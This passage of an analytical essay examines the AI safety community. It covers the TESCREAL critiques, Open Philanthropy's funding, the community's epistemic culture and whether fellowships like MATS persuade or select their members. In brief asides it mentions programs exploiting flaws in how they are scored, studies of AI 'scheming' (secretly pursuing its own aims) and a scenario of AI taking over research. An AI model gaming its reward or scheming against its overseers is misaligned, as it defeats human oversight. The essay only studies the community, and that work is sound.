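The philosopher Alfred Nordmann, whom Gleiberman cites, explains how speculation might crowd out other concerns. A writer begins with an "if", such as superintelligence arriving within fifty years, and moves quickly to a "then", such as the need for urgent policy. Once officials are busy debating the "then", they have less time for existing problems, and nobody examines the "if".

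Critics can cite many problems that AI already causes. For example, Kenyan workers earned as little as $1.32 an hour for labelling descriptions of sexual abuse and violence for OpenAI's filters. When an interviewer asked Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, about present harms such as biometric surveillance, he replied that once we are all extinct, the other issues "cease to even matter".

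*Whose Safety?* (2026) applies the TESCREAL argument to companies' safety rules and concludes that the conditions that oblige a company to act leave out harms to Black people. For example, a company's promise to pause if its model becomes good enough at designing weapons would not help someone whom the model wrongly flags as a criminal.

Companies and investors don't welcome all warnings about AI, which suggests that the warnings are not simply good advertising. A chief executive loses little by saying that AI could be as dangerous as nuclear war, but a law that stopped large training runs would cost companies a great deal of money, and Andreessen and other investors have fought the people who ask for such laws. The flattery argument is therefore convincing about warnings that come without demands, but much less so about Yudkowsky's. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), a study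 of how AI executives talk, makes the related point that longtermism can motivate criticism of AI or make building AGI look like a duty to the future.

The distraction argument claims that concern about extinction draws attention away from present harms. A list of neglected harms can't establish this, because people neglected low-paid workers and racial discrimination long before anyone worried about superintelligence. Critics would have to show that present harms received less coverage, funding or legislation because extinction was in the news.

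Neither argument depends on anyone lying. A company doesn't have to invent a convenient belief if it can hire, fund and quote people who already hold it, and an honest believer is more persuasive than a press officer. Participants who insist that they really are worried are therefore not answering these critics.

### Three hard cases

Effective altruism is one of the seven ideologies grouped under the acronym TESCREAL, so the label covers a woman who gives a tenth of her salary to buy malaria nets and has never thought much about AI. The other six ideologies don't describe her. Gleiberman's distinction between "grassroots" effective altruists and the movement's core fits her better. A critic may be right that her generosity makes the movement look good, but that isn't evidence of what she believes.

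A transhumanist who hopes to live forever might also oppose every rule on AI safety. Torres accounts for this by describing "accelerationists" and "doomers" as two wings of one worldview, and Andreessen even put "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile for a while. But if the bundle includes both wings, knowing that a person belongs to it doesn't help predict whether they would vote for a safety law, and a theory about whose interests an idea serves should make that prediction possible.

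Finally, a computer scientist with no connection to any of the seven ideologies might have seen programs exploit mistakes in how their makers score them, and worry about what a much more capable program would do. Gebru and Torres can allow for her, because they accept that many researchers have never heard of these ideologies, and their claim is about the people who set the goals and provide the funding. But she is a problem for Torres's broader statement that little of what is happening in AI "makes sense outside the TESCREAL framework".

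I. J. Good published his argument for an intelligence explosion 23 years before the first issue of *Extropy*, so the idea is older than the movements that later took it up. The critics can fairly answer that hardly anyone acted on it until then.

### What would show one ideology at work

Suppose 200 of 1,000 AI workers surveyed in San Francisco were transhumanists and 200 were effective altruists. If the two were unrelated, we would expect about 40 people to be both. If 120 were both, something would be connecting them, but it might be a shared argument or a social tie, such as living in the same house.

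A researcher could tell these explanations apart by studying effective altruists who rarely meet anyone from the Bay Area or Oxford, such as the staff of a health charity in Nairobi. If they also drifted towards transhumanism and AI as they thought through their principles, that would suggest the beliefs belong together. If they kept to health work such as buying bed nets, friendship and funding would be the better explanation.

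If there is one ideology, someone who gives up transhumanism should usually lose interest in AI risk too. Brennan says it is not uncommon for effective altruists to worry about AI without accepting transhumanism. The philosopher Peter Singer, who inspired much of effective altruism, has grown more alarmed by longtermism since 2019 but still supports giving to the poor. Both observations seem to fit several groups with shared members better than a single ideology, but they are limited evidence because one is an insider's impression and the other concerns a single philosopher.

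The most useful evidence for the causal claim would be decisions that cost companies money. Gebru and Torres want companies to build well-defined systems for particular jobs. If a company's leaders kept pursuing general AI when they knew that these narrower systems would earn more, a shared vision of the future might explain their choice, since profit could not.

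## Sociologists of knowledge: how the community makes and certifies its claims

Sociologists of knowledge study how people come to trust claims they haven't checked themselves, and they ask the same questions whether the claims are true or false. Most people who believe in the Higgs boson, for example, have never looked at data from a particle detector. They trust physicists, who trust one another's instruments and calculations. For the intelligence explosion, this means setting aside whether Good's argument is correct and asking how a claim about machines nobody has built becomes something careful people will cite, fund or build a career on.

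Like the comparison with religion, the answer can't refute the claim, but it helps us see which checks the claim has passed and who did the checking.

An epistemic community is a network of experts who share causal beliefs, standards of proof and a policy aim. The political scientist Peter Haas popularised the term to explain how scientists influence treaties. An epistemic culture is the set of practices a group uses to produce knowledge and decide what counts as knowledge. The sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina developed this idea by comparing particle physicists and molecular biologists, two groups that decide in quite different ways that a result is real.

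### How a rejected charity became a priority

Both terms apply to how Open Philanthropy came to fund work on AI risk. Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott (2025) reconstruct that history from the organization's own documents in *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*. In 2011 Karnofsky explained why he would not recommend a grant to the institute that became MIRI, although he agreed with many of its most controversial views. He knew little about AI, so he looked to people who should know more, and few of them endorsed the institute. He also thought that if its staff had rare insights, they should be able to turn them into impressive achievements or affiliations.

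In 2015 Open Philanthropy made what it called a "shallow investigation" of AI risk, which consisted of informal conversations with researchers and investors who had publicly warned of global catastrophes. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and an open letter from the Future of Life Institute had meanwhile changed Karnofsky's view. He now thought that no academic field had the relevant expertise, and he knew of nobody who had clearly thought more about the subject than Bostrom or the staff of MIRI. AI safety became a priority for Open Philanthropy, which by 2023 had directed more than $270 million to it, including $14 million to MIRI.

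In 2011 Karnofsky counted experts' lack of interest against MIRI. By 2015 he thought there were no experts on the subject, so he gave that lack of interest little weight. The people he now relied on were an epistemic community, since they agreed about the danger and what to do. In their epistemic culture, long private thought counted as expertise where no discipline existed.

That rule is reasonable, because people have to think about a subject before it can become an academic field. But the people who have thought longest about a danger are mostly those who took it seriously from the start, so a funder who consults them will hear more worry than one who consults computer scientists at random. Karnofsky had other reasons for changing his mind, including the technical problems that researchers had described to him.

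### Four places where claims gain credit

Shazeda Ahmed, who did a doctorate at Berkeley, kept meeting people at AI events who were interested in existential risk and seemed to form a tight cluster outside the mainstream. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried began giving them large sums. Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in the podcast *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that this was the reason for studying them. Ahmed asked the other researchers why the study would matter if the community had dissolved by 2023. Bankman-Fried's exchange collapsed, but the community grew.

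The result was *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, which Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska, Archana Ahlawat, Amy Winecoff and Mona Wang published in the journal *First Monday* in 2024. According to Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, they analysed four "core sites" of the community: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They also had a companion project on how people in AI alignment work, alignment being the part of the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want.

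They argue that several overlapping groups have merged into one epistemic community, in which recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. Their opening example is a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, takes a job building language models and spends the evenings reading safety papers on a forum. The student's friends, career and sources of information now all come from the same community.

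**Forums and career advice** bring people into the community and help them get jobs at companies, universities and policy organisations, where they spread its ideas. Some members worry about this process. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach*, a forum post, describes newcomers who are confused by the arguments but "walk away regardless believing the conclusions". It also considers the reply that people can do useful work without being able to defend the case for it. Ahmed met people wearing effective altruism T-shirts and the like who said they didn't agree with all the ideas but really liked the community.

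**Forecasting** lets the group replace claims like "machines may one day surpass us" with ones a funder can use in a calculation, like "a 10% chance within twenty years". In a forum thread called *Stripped of all AI-centred argumentation, the reply is left mostly empty*, the Forecasting Research Institute defended its work by saying that it had informed AI companies' policies and advised senior American security officials, though it could not share many details. It added that forecasts play a huge role in people's career decisions. This supports Ahmed's point about influence. But the institute also compares the safety community's forecasts with those of more typical experts, an outside check of the kind critics ask for.

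Such checks need forecasters who disagree with one another. After a new start-up caused a row over three people from a single organisation, *casebash's Shortform* suggested that forecasting and evaluation groups should be more careful about whom they hire. More careful hiring might protect the trust that lets people share information with forecasters, but it might also leave the groups with fewer employees who doubt the danger.

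**Research papers** turn a general worry into problems that a computer scientist can work on. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examines how well such papers support their claims. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, nine discussed their limitations, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central result. Because the sample was so small, the true share of papers with independent checks could be as high as 28%. One person did all the coding, and there was no comparison group, so the pilot can't show whether alignment researchers support their claims less well than other AI researchers.

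**Prize competitions** pay people to work on the community's questions and let the sponsor decide what counts as a good answer. In 2023 Open Philanthropy rewarded the best challenges to its own views on AI. In the comments on *Announcing the winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI*, a reader said that the winning entries pointed towards less worry and asked how far the organisation had changed its mind. A staff member replied that even the judges' views had not moved "a ton". An outsider can't easily tell whether the challenges were weak or the judges were stubborn, because the sponsor's own staff chose the winners and reported the effect.

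Most sciences have forums, prizes and career advice, so none of these is suspicious by itself. Ahmed worries that the same circle runs and funds so much of this activity, and that outsiders often don't notice. Some professors took money from Bankman-Fried's fund to get out of teaching for a term, thinking it was an ordinary grant. When the psychologist Molly Crockett asked whether the community had a culture of disclosure, as people now expect when tobacco companies pay for research, Ahmed said it was closer to the opposite. Ahmed's group had seen forum users advise one another not to mention a connection with effective altruism.

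Ahmed also thinks better-funded voices crowd out others, and that a "manufactured urgency" leads politicians to spend time on speculative dangers instead of testing solutions to present ones. The complaint about disclosure holds whatever one thinks of AI, but calling the urgency "manufactured" assumes that the danger is not urgent, a question the method was supposed to leave open.

The same questions apply to the critics. Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who edited the issue of *First Monday* in which Ahmed's paper appeared, told Hendrix that they had looked for papers about power that were struggling to find a publisher. The contributors then reviewed one another's work in what Metcalf called a "supportive" process. In *Abstracted Away* (2026), three researchers who felt alienated among computer scientists describe how they found one another and ran a reading group on Gebru and Torres's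 paper about TESCREAL. Safety researchers also built sympathetic venues after the mainstream turned them away. The critics had much less money, but friendly reviewing is a weakness in both groups.

### From a moral view to a grant

Taillandier and colleagues studied how effective altruists decide what to fund, and compared AI safety with tropical diseases and with meat grown from animal cells. For AI safety they drew on 46 interviews from 2016 to 2021 with effective altruists, transhumanists and researchers on existential risk in the Bay Area, Oxford, Cambridge and London, and then did 15 more. They call the work of building rankings and estimates "metric work". In the case of AI, it goes roughly like this:

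1. A philosopher argues that people in the distant future matter as much as people alive now.
2. A ranking by importance, tractability and neglectedness puts those future people on the same scale as malaria patients.
3. A forecast supplies a probability that AI will threaten them, which the ranking needs before it can give AI a score.
4. A funder who accepts that most grants will fail, provided a few succeed hugely, can then treat the uncertainty as a normal feature of a good bet.

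Eventually, the idea that future people matter has its own budget and staff who assess proposals. This can happen without anyone having shown that any particular grant will reduce the danger.

The interviews suggest that the moral premise is a large part of what persuades people. One graduate student in computer science had long rejected the arguments about AI because they conflicted with what he knew about machine learning. He changed his mind after thinking about the ethics of future populations. A computer science professor said that "maybe if I were a better person" he would spend more time on AI safety, but he would lose his funding and could not support as many students. These are only two people, but neither gave a discovery about AI as his reason.

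Many interviewees had doubts about the numbers. A donor who gave mostly to malaria charities called the expected values in longtermist arguments "kind of like magic numbers". A fellow of Bostrom's institute hoped the new priorities were not "the fad of a weird longtermist cult". Someone at Open Philanthropy thought the leaders had moved further towards existential risk than the rest of the movement.

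An estimate of the value of AI safety can't go wrong as visibly as an estimate of the value of treating tropical diseases. In 2012 Giving What We Can lowered its estimate of how much good deworming does after outsiders found serious errors in the figures behind it. GiveWell later dropped a leading deworming charity from its top list. Lab-grown meat is an intermediate case, because everyone will be able to check forecasts about it against its price. Its promoters expected it to compete on price within about a decade. A charity evaluator thought 10 to 70 years more realistic but recommended the promoters anyway.

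Taillandier and colleagues find a conflict between two ideals of philanthropy. In the technocratic ideal, experts measure how much good each option does and steadily move money towards the best. In the disruptive ideal, a bold donor backs a breakthrough that the experts have missed. Open Philanthropy followed the disruptive ideal when it trusted Bostrom and MIRI despite academics' indifference. It then followed the technocratic ideal by paying universities to produce experts on AI safety. The metrics did not settle which ideal was right, because people who disagreed could each make the framework fit their intuitions.

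This account suits the years when a few philanthropists paid for most of the field. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, which compares grants with research output, finds that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. It also finds that money and scientific attention rarely go together. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, got about 37 times as much attention as its roughly $1 million in grants would predict. Companies do much of that research themselves, so the gap doesn't show that money is unimportant, but grant-makers can't have steered the whole field through their rankings.

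### A movement without a public

Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, describe the movement against AI catastrophe as a project of elites and compare it with the campaigns over climate change and animal welfare. Those campaigners presented their causes early on as social problems, so ordinary people could help by eating less meat, recycling or joining a protest. The founders of AI safety presented theirs as a technical problem, so people who couldn't do advanced computer science had little to contribute.

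Campos and Schiff think this deprived the movement of several useful methods. In the United States, the animal welfare campaigner Henry Spira had few resources but won concessions from large companies. He threatened the public image of firms such as Revlon with advertisements and demonstrations while talking regularly to their employees. The AI safety community has many contacts inside companies but has had few demonstrators. It has also lacked a "radical flank", meaning activists whose demands are extreme enough to make moderates look reasonable, though researchers have found that such activists can also do harm.

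Relying on a few rich donors is risky, as Bankman-Fried's downfall showed. The people trying to prevent harm from AI are also often close friends of those who might cause it. Campos and Schiff compare this to environmental activists being close friends with oil executives. They suspect these friendships make it harder to fund anything that would seem hostile to AI companies.

The same friendships have been useful. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety got the heads of nearly all the leading AI companies to sign a statement that AI might cause human extinction. Climate campaigners could hardly have expected the same of oil companies. A mass following also doesn't guarantee success, since global carbon emissions kept rising for decades after climate change became a popular cause. Campos and Schiff accept that nuclear safety, which was also mostly the work of experts, might be a closer comparison.

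Their case for wider involvement looks stronger now that many people are afraid of AI. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that a technical community raised the alarm before building a broad coalition to turn people's fear and anger into political action. The article was written after a violent attack that the campaign group PauseAI condemned.

### Two fields that seldom write together

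Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that defining AI safety as any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI fits badly with how people in the field talk about it. This simple definition would include a study of biased hiring software. Such work belongs to AI ethics, whose researchers study problems such as bias and surveillance and might seem natural allies of the AI safety community.

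The two groups can use the word "safety" to mean different things. In *Contesting AI Safety*, Wang (2024) compares a 2022 White House blueprint that covers discrimination with a California bill about mass casualties and huge financial losses. A model could be safe by one standard and dangerous by the other. Wang calls safety a "boundary object", a loose idea that lets different groups cooperate without agreeing on a definition.

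In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (December 2025) tried to measure whether safety and ethics researchers cooperate. They used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. About 45% were purely about safety, 46% were purely about ethics, and the rest were mixed. They then mapped who had written papers with whom, keeping only authors with at least two papers.

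| Measure | Result | By chance |
|---|---|---|
| Collaborations within the same field | 83.1% | about 50% |
| Shortest links between the fields that run through the best-connected 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
| Pairs of safety and ethics authors within five co-authorship steps of each other | 16.9% | 21.5% |

The 50% chance figure is a rough one that assumes two groups of similar size whose members choose co-authors at random. The other two come from shuffling the labels "safety" and "ethics" among the same authors.

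The first row is good evidence that the fields work separately, but the other rows are much weaker evidence. Roytburg and Miller stress that contact between the fields depends on a handful of people, but a few well-connected authors would hold more than half of the links even if the labels were assigned at random. When they removed the 100 best-connected authors, the links through the top 1% disappeared, but the same happened with shuffled labels.

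Roytburg and Miller found that 51% of the authors they mapped had worked on both subjects. The published percentages fit together if they left these authors out of the 83.1% or assigned each of them to one side, and either choice would make the fields look more separate than they are. We also don't know how this separation compares with that between other neighbouring specialities, such as heart surgery and cancer surgery, where surgeons from the two fields probably write few papers together too.

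The study also leaves out forum posts and preprints (papers posted before any review), so it misses much of the writing that critics consider most insular. Some of the safety authors it covers work on topics such as making models robust to unfamiliar data, which doesn't require an interest in existential risk.

### Speed and scrutiny

People who publish on forums say formal publication is too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer for its article *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that even the fastest conferences take about three months. If you expect AI to overtake people within two years, that is an eighth of the time left. Peer review is also poor across machine learning, and overworked academics sometimes use ChatGPT to do it. A post on LessWrong can get detailed, thoughtful comments much sooner, and anybody can read it for free.

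Some effective altruists doubt that comments and upvotes can replace peer review. *Against EA community received wisdom on practical*, another forum post, expresses this doubt and points out that many communities have tried to design good institutions for finding the truth, and that nearly every academic discipline ended up with peer review. Governments rely on it because officials lack the time and expertise to judge technical work themselves.

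Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, reports that researchers in language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability don't engage with their field and so reinvent its methods. It also reports that another group of researchers compares studies of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims, with attempts fifty years ago to teach apes language. They fear that people who expect a particular result will read too much into ambiguous behaviour, especially when a small set of overlapping authors writes most of the papers.

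Informal publication is also less open than it looks. Anyone can read the AI Alignment Forum, but becoming a member requires "significant trust" from existing members, and a job in alignment is not enough. Inside companies, openness depends on the employer. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the bar was "much, much lower" for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides.

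The need for speed is a good argument for publishing before review, as most machine learning researchers now do by posting preprints, but not for having no outside review at all. In 2023 David Krueger, an AI professor who works on existential risk, listed the reasons that safety researchers outside universities gave him for avoiding the usual venues. They were too busy and nobody wanted to do it, they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, and everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them. Only the first reason has much to do with time. Independent replication, which Navaie found in none of the ten papers, can start after a result is public, so it need not delay anyone who wants to use the result.

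## Training programmes and conferences: do they persuade people or select them?

Many people who write on the safety forums joined through the community's own courses, fellowships and conferences. Critics such as Ahmed think the community makes new believers there. Organisers more often describe the programmes as a way to find talented people who already care and get them working sooner. If the critics are right, the programmes help explain why so many people expect an intelligence explosion, but if the organisers are right, the explanation lies earlier, in whatever made people apply.

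### From a reading group to a job

Imagine a physics student called Ruth who sees a poster for an AI safety reading group in 2024. Students run these groups with support from donor-funded charities such as Kairos, and almost anyone can join without applying. The readings usually give several reasons to worry about AI, including the chance that AI will speed up AI research. Ruth finds the readings interesting and likes the people.

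Next she takes an online course from BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that began as reading groups at the University of Cambridge in 2021. It has trained more than 10,000 people, 3,500 of them in 2024, and has raised $71 million. Most students start with a course called AGI Strategy, which covers where AI is heading and what it would take for that to go well. It isn't hard to get in. In 2022 BlueDot offered places to 342 of 450 applicants.

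BlueDot Impact is open about wanting to recruit. According to its *2022 AI alignment course impact*, one aim of that year's course was to motivate participants to work in the field. BlueDot tells prospective students on its *Technical AI Safety* page that it runs "a talent pipeline, not just a course". Staff look out for promising students, introduce them to hiring managers and give small grants to those who are ready to start something.

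Someone on the course suggests that Ruth ask 80,000 Hours for career advice, which is free because donors pay for it. In *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), the organisation announced that it would concentrate on helping people make the arrival of AGI go safely, since companies might plausibly build it within a decade. Ruth could accept that timeline and still doubt that machines would then improve themselves quickly.

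80,000 Hours had only four advisers at the end of 2025, according to its *Half-year update*, so few people get a personal call. Its website and podcast reach many more. 80,000 Hours reports that 58% of respondents to a 2022 survey of effective altruists said the organisation was important for getting them involved in the movement, a larger share than named anything else. It has also restarted its headhunting service, so it searches for candidates on employers' behalf as well as helping people find jobs.

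In the 2010s Ruth might also have gone to a four-day workshop at the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a Bay Area charity with close ties to LessWrong and MIRI. Instructors taught habits of thought such as "double crux", in which two people who disagree look for a claim that would change both their minds if it turned out differently. About one in nine of CFAR's programmes focused on AI safety, including a three-week summer training that MIRI paid for.

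A case study in CFAR (2017) concerns Benya Fallenstein, who did not need persuading about AI. She had already done research with MIRI but could not face leaving her doctorate to work there. After a workshop in 2013, a conversation with a CFAR staff member helped her work out why. She decided that the problems were fixable and took the job.

In 2026 Ruth applies to MATS, a twelve-week fellowship, mostly in Berkeley and London, in which each fellow does research under an established mentor. (The initials now stand for Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security.) It is much harder to get into than BlueDot's courses. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) gives these figures for the summer programme:

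| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed a first screening by a language model | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached review by mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
| Got a work test or interview | 519 | 23.6% |
| Made at least one mentor's ranked list | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

In summer 2022 MATS had accepted about a third of its applicants.

The MATS programme that starts in January 2027 offers a stipend of $6,400 a month, housing, meals, travel and up to $16,000 a month of computing for technical projects. Coefficient Giving is among its donors. What fellows learn about fast AI self-improvement depends on their mentor. About three quarters of the summer applicants chose the empirical track, alone or with other tracks, and its work is mostly experiments on existing models. But one project in the autumn 2026 programme builds on *AI 2027*,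 a widely read scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and produce a superintelligence within about a year.

If all goes well, Ruth then gets a job at an AI company, a nonprofit or a government institute. Sometimes the trainer is also the employer. GovAI (2026), which does research on AI policy, reported offering more permanent posts to three of its former research scholars.

MATS surveyed its alumni in 2025 and broke down the answers of 106 of them by employer. It counted about 101 working at AI safety organisations and about 86 at frontier AI companies. Most must therefore be in both groups, perhaps because MATS (2026) counts a company's safety team as both. We can't tell from these figures how many worked somewhere independent of the companies.

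### What the meetings joined up

Ruth's route depends on contacts between researchers, donors and companies. Few such contacts existed before January 2015, when the Future of Life Institute (FLI) created many of them at a conference in Puerto Rico. Four of FLI's five founders had attended CFAR workshops, and volunteers from a rationalist group house in Boston helped organise the conference.

The conference brought leading academic and industry researchers together with people who had worried about AI for years. It also connected both groups with Musk, who gave $10 million for safety research. Open Philanthropy added $1.2 million. More than 8,000 people, including Peter Norvig of Google and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, eventually signed an open letter that came out of the meeting. Victoria Krakovna, one of FLI's founders, met the leaders of DeepMind there and later joined its safety team.

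FLI's second large meeting, in January 2017, took place at Asilomar in California, where biologists had met in 1975 to agree on rules for genetic engineering. This time the main product was a list of 23 principles. The organisers kept only those that at least 90% of participants supported. One principle says that AI systems designed to improve themselves recursively must be subject to strict safety and control measures. Someone who thinks an intelligence explosion is very unlikely could still sign that, so the signatures are poor evidence of what people expected. FLI then published articles on the principles one at a time, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI 2017 Annual Report* (2018).

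The Asilomar conference brought together the leaders of rival companies and their critics. Musk, Hassabis, Kurzweil and Bostrom sat on the same panel about superintelligence. Optimists and worriers were sharing a stage again, four years after the Singularity Institute sold its Summit.

Effective Altruism Global presented AI risk to people who had mostly come for other reasons. In 2015 the conference met at Google's offices in Mountain View, where Musk, Bostrom, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and MIRI's director Nate Soares discussed the dangers of AI before an audience that included many donors to poverty charities. The Centre for Effective Altruism now runs these conferences and supports smaller ones, called EAGx, that local organisers run around the world. One of its main measures of success is the number of new connections attendees make per dollar spent. A conference could therefore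 score well by introducing attendees to future employers, even if it changed nobody's mind.

Many of the community's gatherings now take place at Lighthaven, a former inn in Berkeley. Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind LessWrong, runs the venue. Bloggers and forum writers meet there at LessOnline, and forecasters meet at Manifest. At The Curve, staff of AI companies argue with safety researchers, officials and journalists. Forum writers can talk at Lighthaven with people who train the models they worry about. Much of the field's discussion had always taken place among people who knew one another from the internet, and the venue gave them a place to hold it in person.

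### How many people, and who they are

The AI safety field is small relative to the number of courses on the subject. McAleese (2025), in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, listed organisations, visited their websites and estimated how many full-time staff worked on AI safety at each. The total was about 1,100 people, of whom 600 did technical work and 500 did policy, advocacy and similar work. McAleese's estimate for 2022 was 400.

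The increase looks like growth of about 40% a year, but some of it probably comes from better counting. In McAleese's own model, the non-technical side grows by about 30% a year. Working backwards from 500 at that rate gives roughly 230 people in 2022, more than twice the earlier estimate of 100.

Commenters found both undercounts and overcounts in McAleese's figures. McAleese listed ten people at a Berkeley research centre, but a member of staff counted about 18. McAleese also listed 25 at a Cambridge institute, but somebody there thought that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. The larger problem is that McAleese counted people at AI safety organisations, which leaves out academics who do similar work under another name. BlueDot Impact's estimate that "only a few thousand people" work on making AI go well is newer, but it comes from an advertisement to prospective students.

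The people who enter the field are young and well educated. Participants in CFAR's 2014 and 2015 workshops had an average age of 27. Of the 63 fellows in MATS's winter 2023–24 programme, 48% were still studying for a degree and another 10% already had a doctorate, according to MATS. Respondents to the 2020 EA Survey, which covered the wider effective altruism movement, were also young, with a median age of 27. Of these respondents, 71% were men, and more lived in the United States than in any other country, with Britain second. Many effective altruists don't work on AI, so the survey is only a rough guide to the AI safety community.

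Clay (2025), in *AI Safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised for researchers*, argues that most training programmes select and produce researchers, although the field has a greater shortage of people who can run organisations or campaign. Employers then tend to fill those other jobs with former researchers.

### How to get a high success rate without doing anything

The programmes report impressive outcomes. MATS says that about 80% of its 446 alumni work in AI safety or security and that around 10% have co-founded start-ups in the field. BlueDot advertises that a quarter of its graduates get "impactful roles" within six months of finishing a course, but it doesn't define the term. A quarter of 10,000 alumni would be 2,500 people, more than twice McAleese's count of the whole field. BlueDot must either include many jobs that McAleese would not, or base its figure on a smaller group of graduates.

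The main problem with these figures is that the programmes don't publish what happened to similar people who did not take part. Suppose 2,000 people apply for 100 places on a fellowship. Of these, 400 are committed to AI safety, and 70% of them will be working on it in two years whether or not they get in. The other 1,600 are curious, and 10% of them will end up in the field, again whether or not they get in. If the selectors are good at recognising commitment, close to 70% of the fellows will be working on AI safety two years later, even though the fellowship had no effect on their careers.

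| | Committed | Curious | Working in the field two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted | 90 | 10 | 63 + 1 = 64 out of 100 (64%) |
| Rejected | 310 | 1,590 | 217 + 159 = 376 out of 1,900 (20%) |

Alumni are three times as likely as rejected applicants to work in the field, and the fellowship had nothing to do with it.

In practice, selectors look for something close to commitment. In MATS's formula for empirical research, half of an applicant's score comes from research skills. MATS counts that half in full if the applicant's experience is directly relevant to the projects, but multiplies it by 0.6 if the experience is distant. MATS (2026) also found that references from AI safety organisations predicted a successful application better than any other type of reference. About 26% of the summer's applicants had applied before, according to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than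 first-timers?* (2026), and these people would have needed little persuading that the subject matters.

Reports from past participants also suggest that the programmes select people more than they persuade them. In a survey for *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, 30% of the alumni who answered said they would have taken part without any stipend. CFAR (2017) interviewed some of its most successful alumni, 12 of whom it had picked for their work on AI safety. All 12 had known about the subject before they came to CFAR, and for eight it was already a major focus. CFAR had left out people whose careers it didn't seem to have affected much, so if its workshops often won over people new to AI safety, we would expect to find some among these 12.

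### Some evidence of persuasion

BlueDot's follow-up of its 2022 course is more informative than most, because staff compared what participants did later with the plans in their applications. At the start, 18 of the 342 participants were working on AI safety, and by early 2024 the number had risen to 123. Of the 105 newcomers, 85 had already wanted to work in the field when they applied. The other 20 had been planning something else or had no plans.

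BlueDot thinks most of those 20 would not be in the field without the course. Even if that is true of all 20, they are 6% of the participants, and they too had chosen to apply for a course on AI alignment. ChatGPT came out later in 2022 and may also have changed some minds.

A programme can mostly select people who already agree and still be a good use of a donor's money. The course cost about £440 per student, or £150,000 altogether. That comes to £7,500 for each of the 20 students who made up the six per cent, and few employers could recruit a researcher for that amount.

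The other 85 may have benefited too, as many of them told BlueDot that the course had helped them find a suitable job sooner. Such help is neither persuasion nor selection, and it may be what the programmes do best. When MATS asked its alumni how it had helped them, 32 mentioned research or technical skill, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor, none of which requires a change of mind about AI.

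The best study of a conference found no evidence that it persuaded people. Fodor and Tidmarsh (2024) helped to organise an EAGx conference in Melbourne in September 2023. They surveyed attendees and people on the mailing lists who did not attend, around the time of the conference and again six months later. They asked how many events people went to, how many friends they had in the movement, how much they gave, and what priority they assigned to AI risk and other causes. Among the 78 people who answered both times, the two groups changed by about the same amount on every measure except donations. Fodor and Tidmarsh think the donations differed because some people in the comparison group gave once a year and the second survey missed their gift.

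The surveys could rule out effects larger than about 20% on most measures, but they could easily have missed a conference that transforms the life of one attendee in ten, since only about 15% of attendees answered both. Attendees also started with more friends in the movement, 12.9 on average against 4.9 for non-attendees. Most attendees were already effective altruists, so there was little left to persuade them of.

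Persuasion may happen among friends, over years. Krakovna had not thought much about AI safety before 2011, when she went to an early version of CFAR's workshop. She moved to Boston that autumn for a doctorate, got to know rationalists she had met at the workshop, and took the danger more seriously after talking to them. By 2014 she was helping to found FLI. She thinks she would be less likely to work on AI safety had she been less involved with the Boston group. A survey six months after the workshop would not have picked this up. However, this is one person's recollection, and CFAR chose the case to illustrate its influence.

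### How to tell the difference

The easiest good test would be what economists call a regression discontinuity design, which here would compare people who only just got in with people who only just missed. MATS put 63 people on its waiting list in summer 2026, and the highest-ranked of them were probably about as promising as the last people to receive offers. If the fellowship itself changes people's careers, the careers of these two groups should differ noticeably.

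It works best if scores near the line are mostly noise, and MATS's own analysis suggests that they are. Across three earlier cohorts, information from applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings of their fellows. A coding test that helped to predict who got in did not predict those ratings at all. (Mentors only rate people who were good enough to get in, which makes any test look less useful than it is.)

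One cohort would be too small, because with 63 people on each side and about half of them entering the field, chance alone could produce a gap of 17 percentage points. Pooling four such cohorts would halve the gap that chance could produce.

To measure persuasion, a researcher would also have to ask about beliefs. Suppose all applicants estimate the probability that AI systems will be running AI research without human help within ten years. Applicants close to the admission cutoff say 40% on average, while physics graduates who have never applied to such a programme say 15%. A year later, the applicants who just got in say 52% and those who just missed say 47%. The initial gap of 25 points is due to selection, or to earlier influences such as Ruth's reading group. The year's news probably accounts for seven points of the later increase, since people moved that far without the fellowship.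 The fellowship itself raised the average estimate by another five points.

A comparison of applicants near the admissions cutoff doesn't measure the programme's effect on exceptional fellows, and organisers might argue that a few of these fellows produce most of the benefit. But exceptional people are also the most likely to have entered the field without help. A lottery among all the good applicants would measure the effect on them too, but it would mean turning away some of the best candidates, which is hard to accept for people who think they have only a few years.

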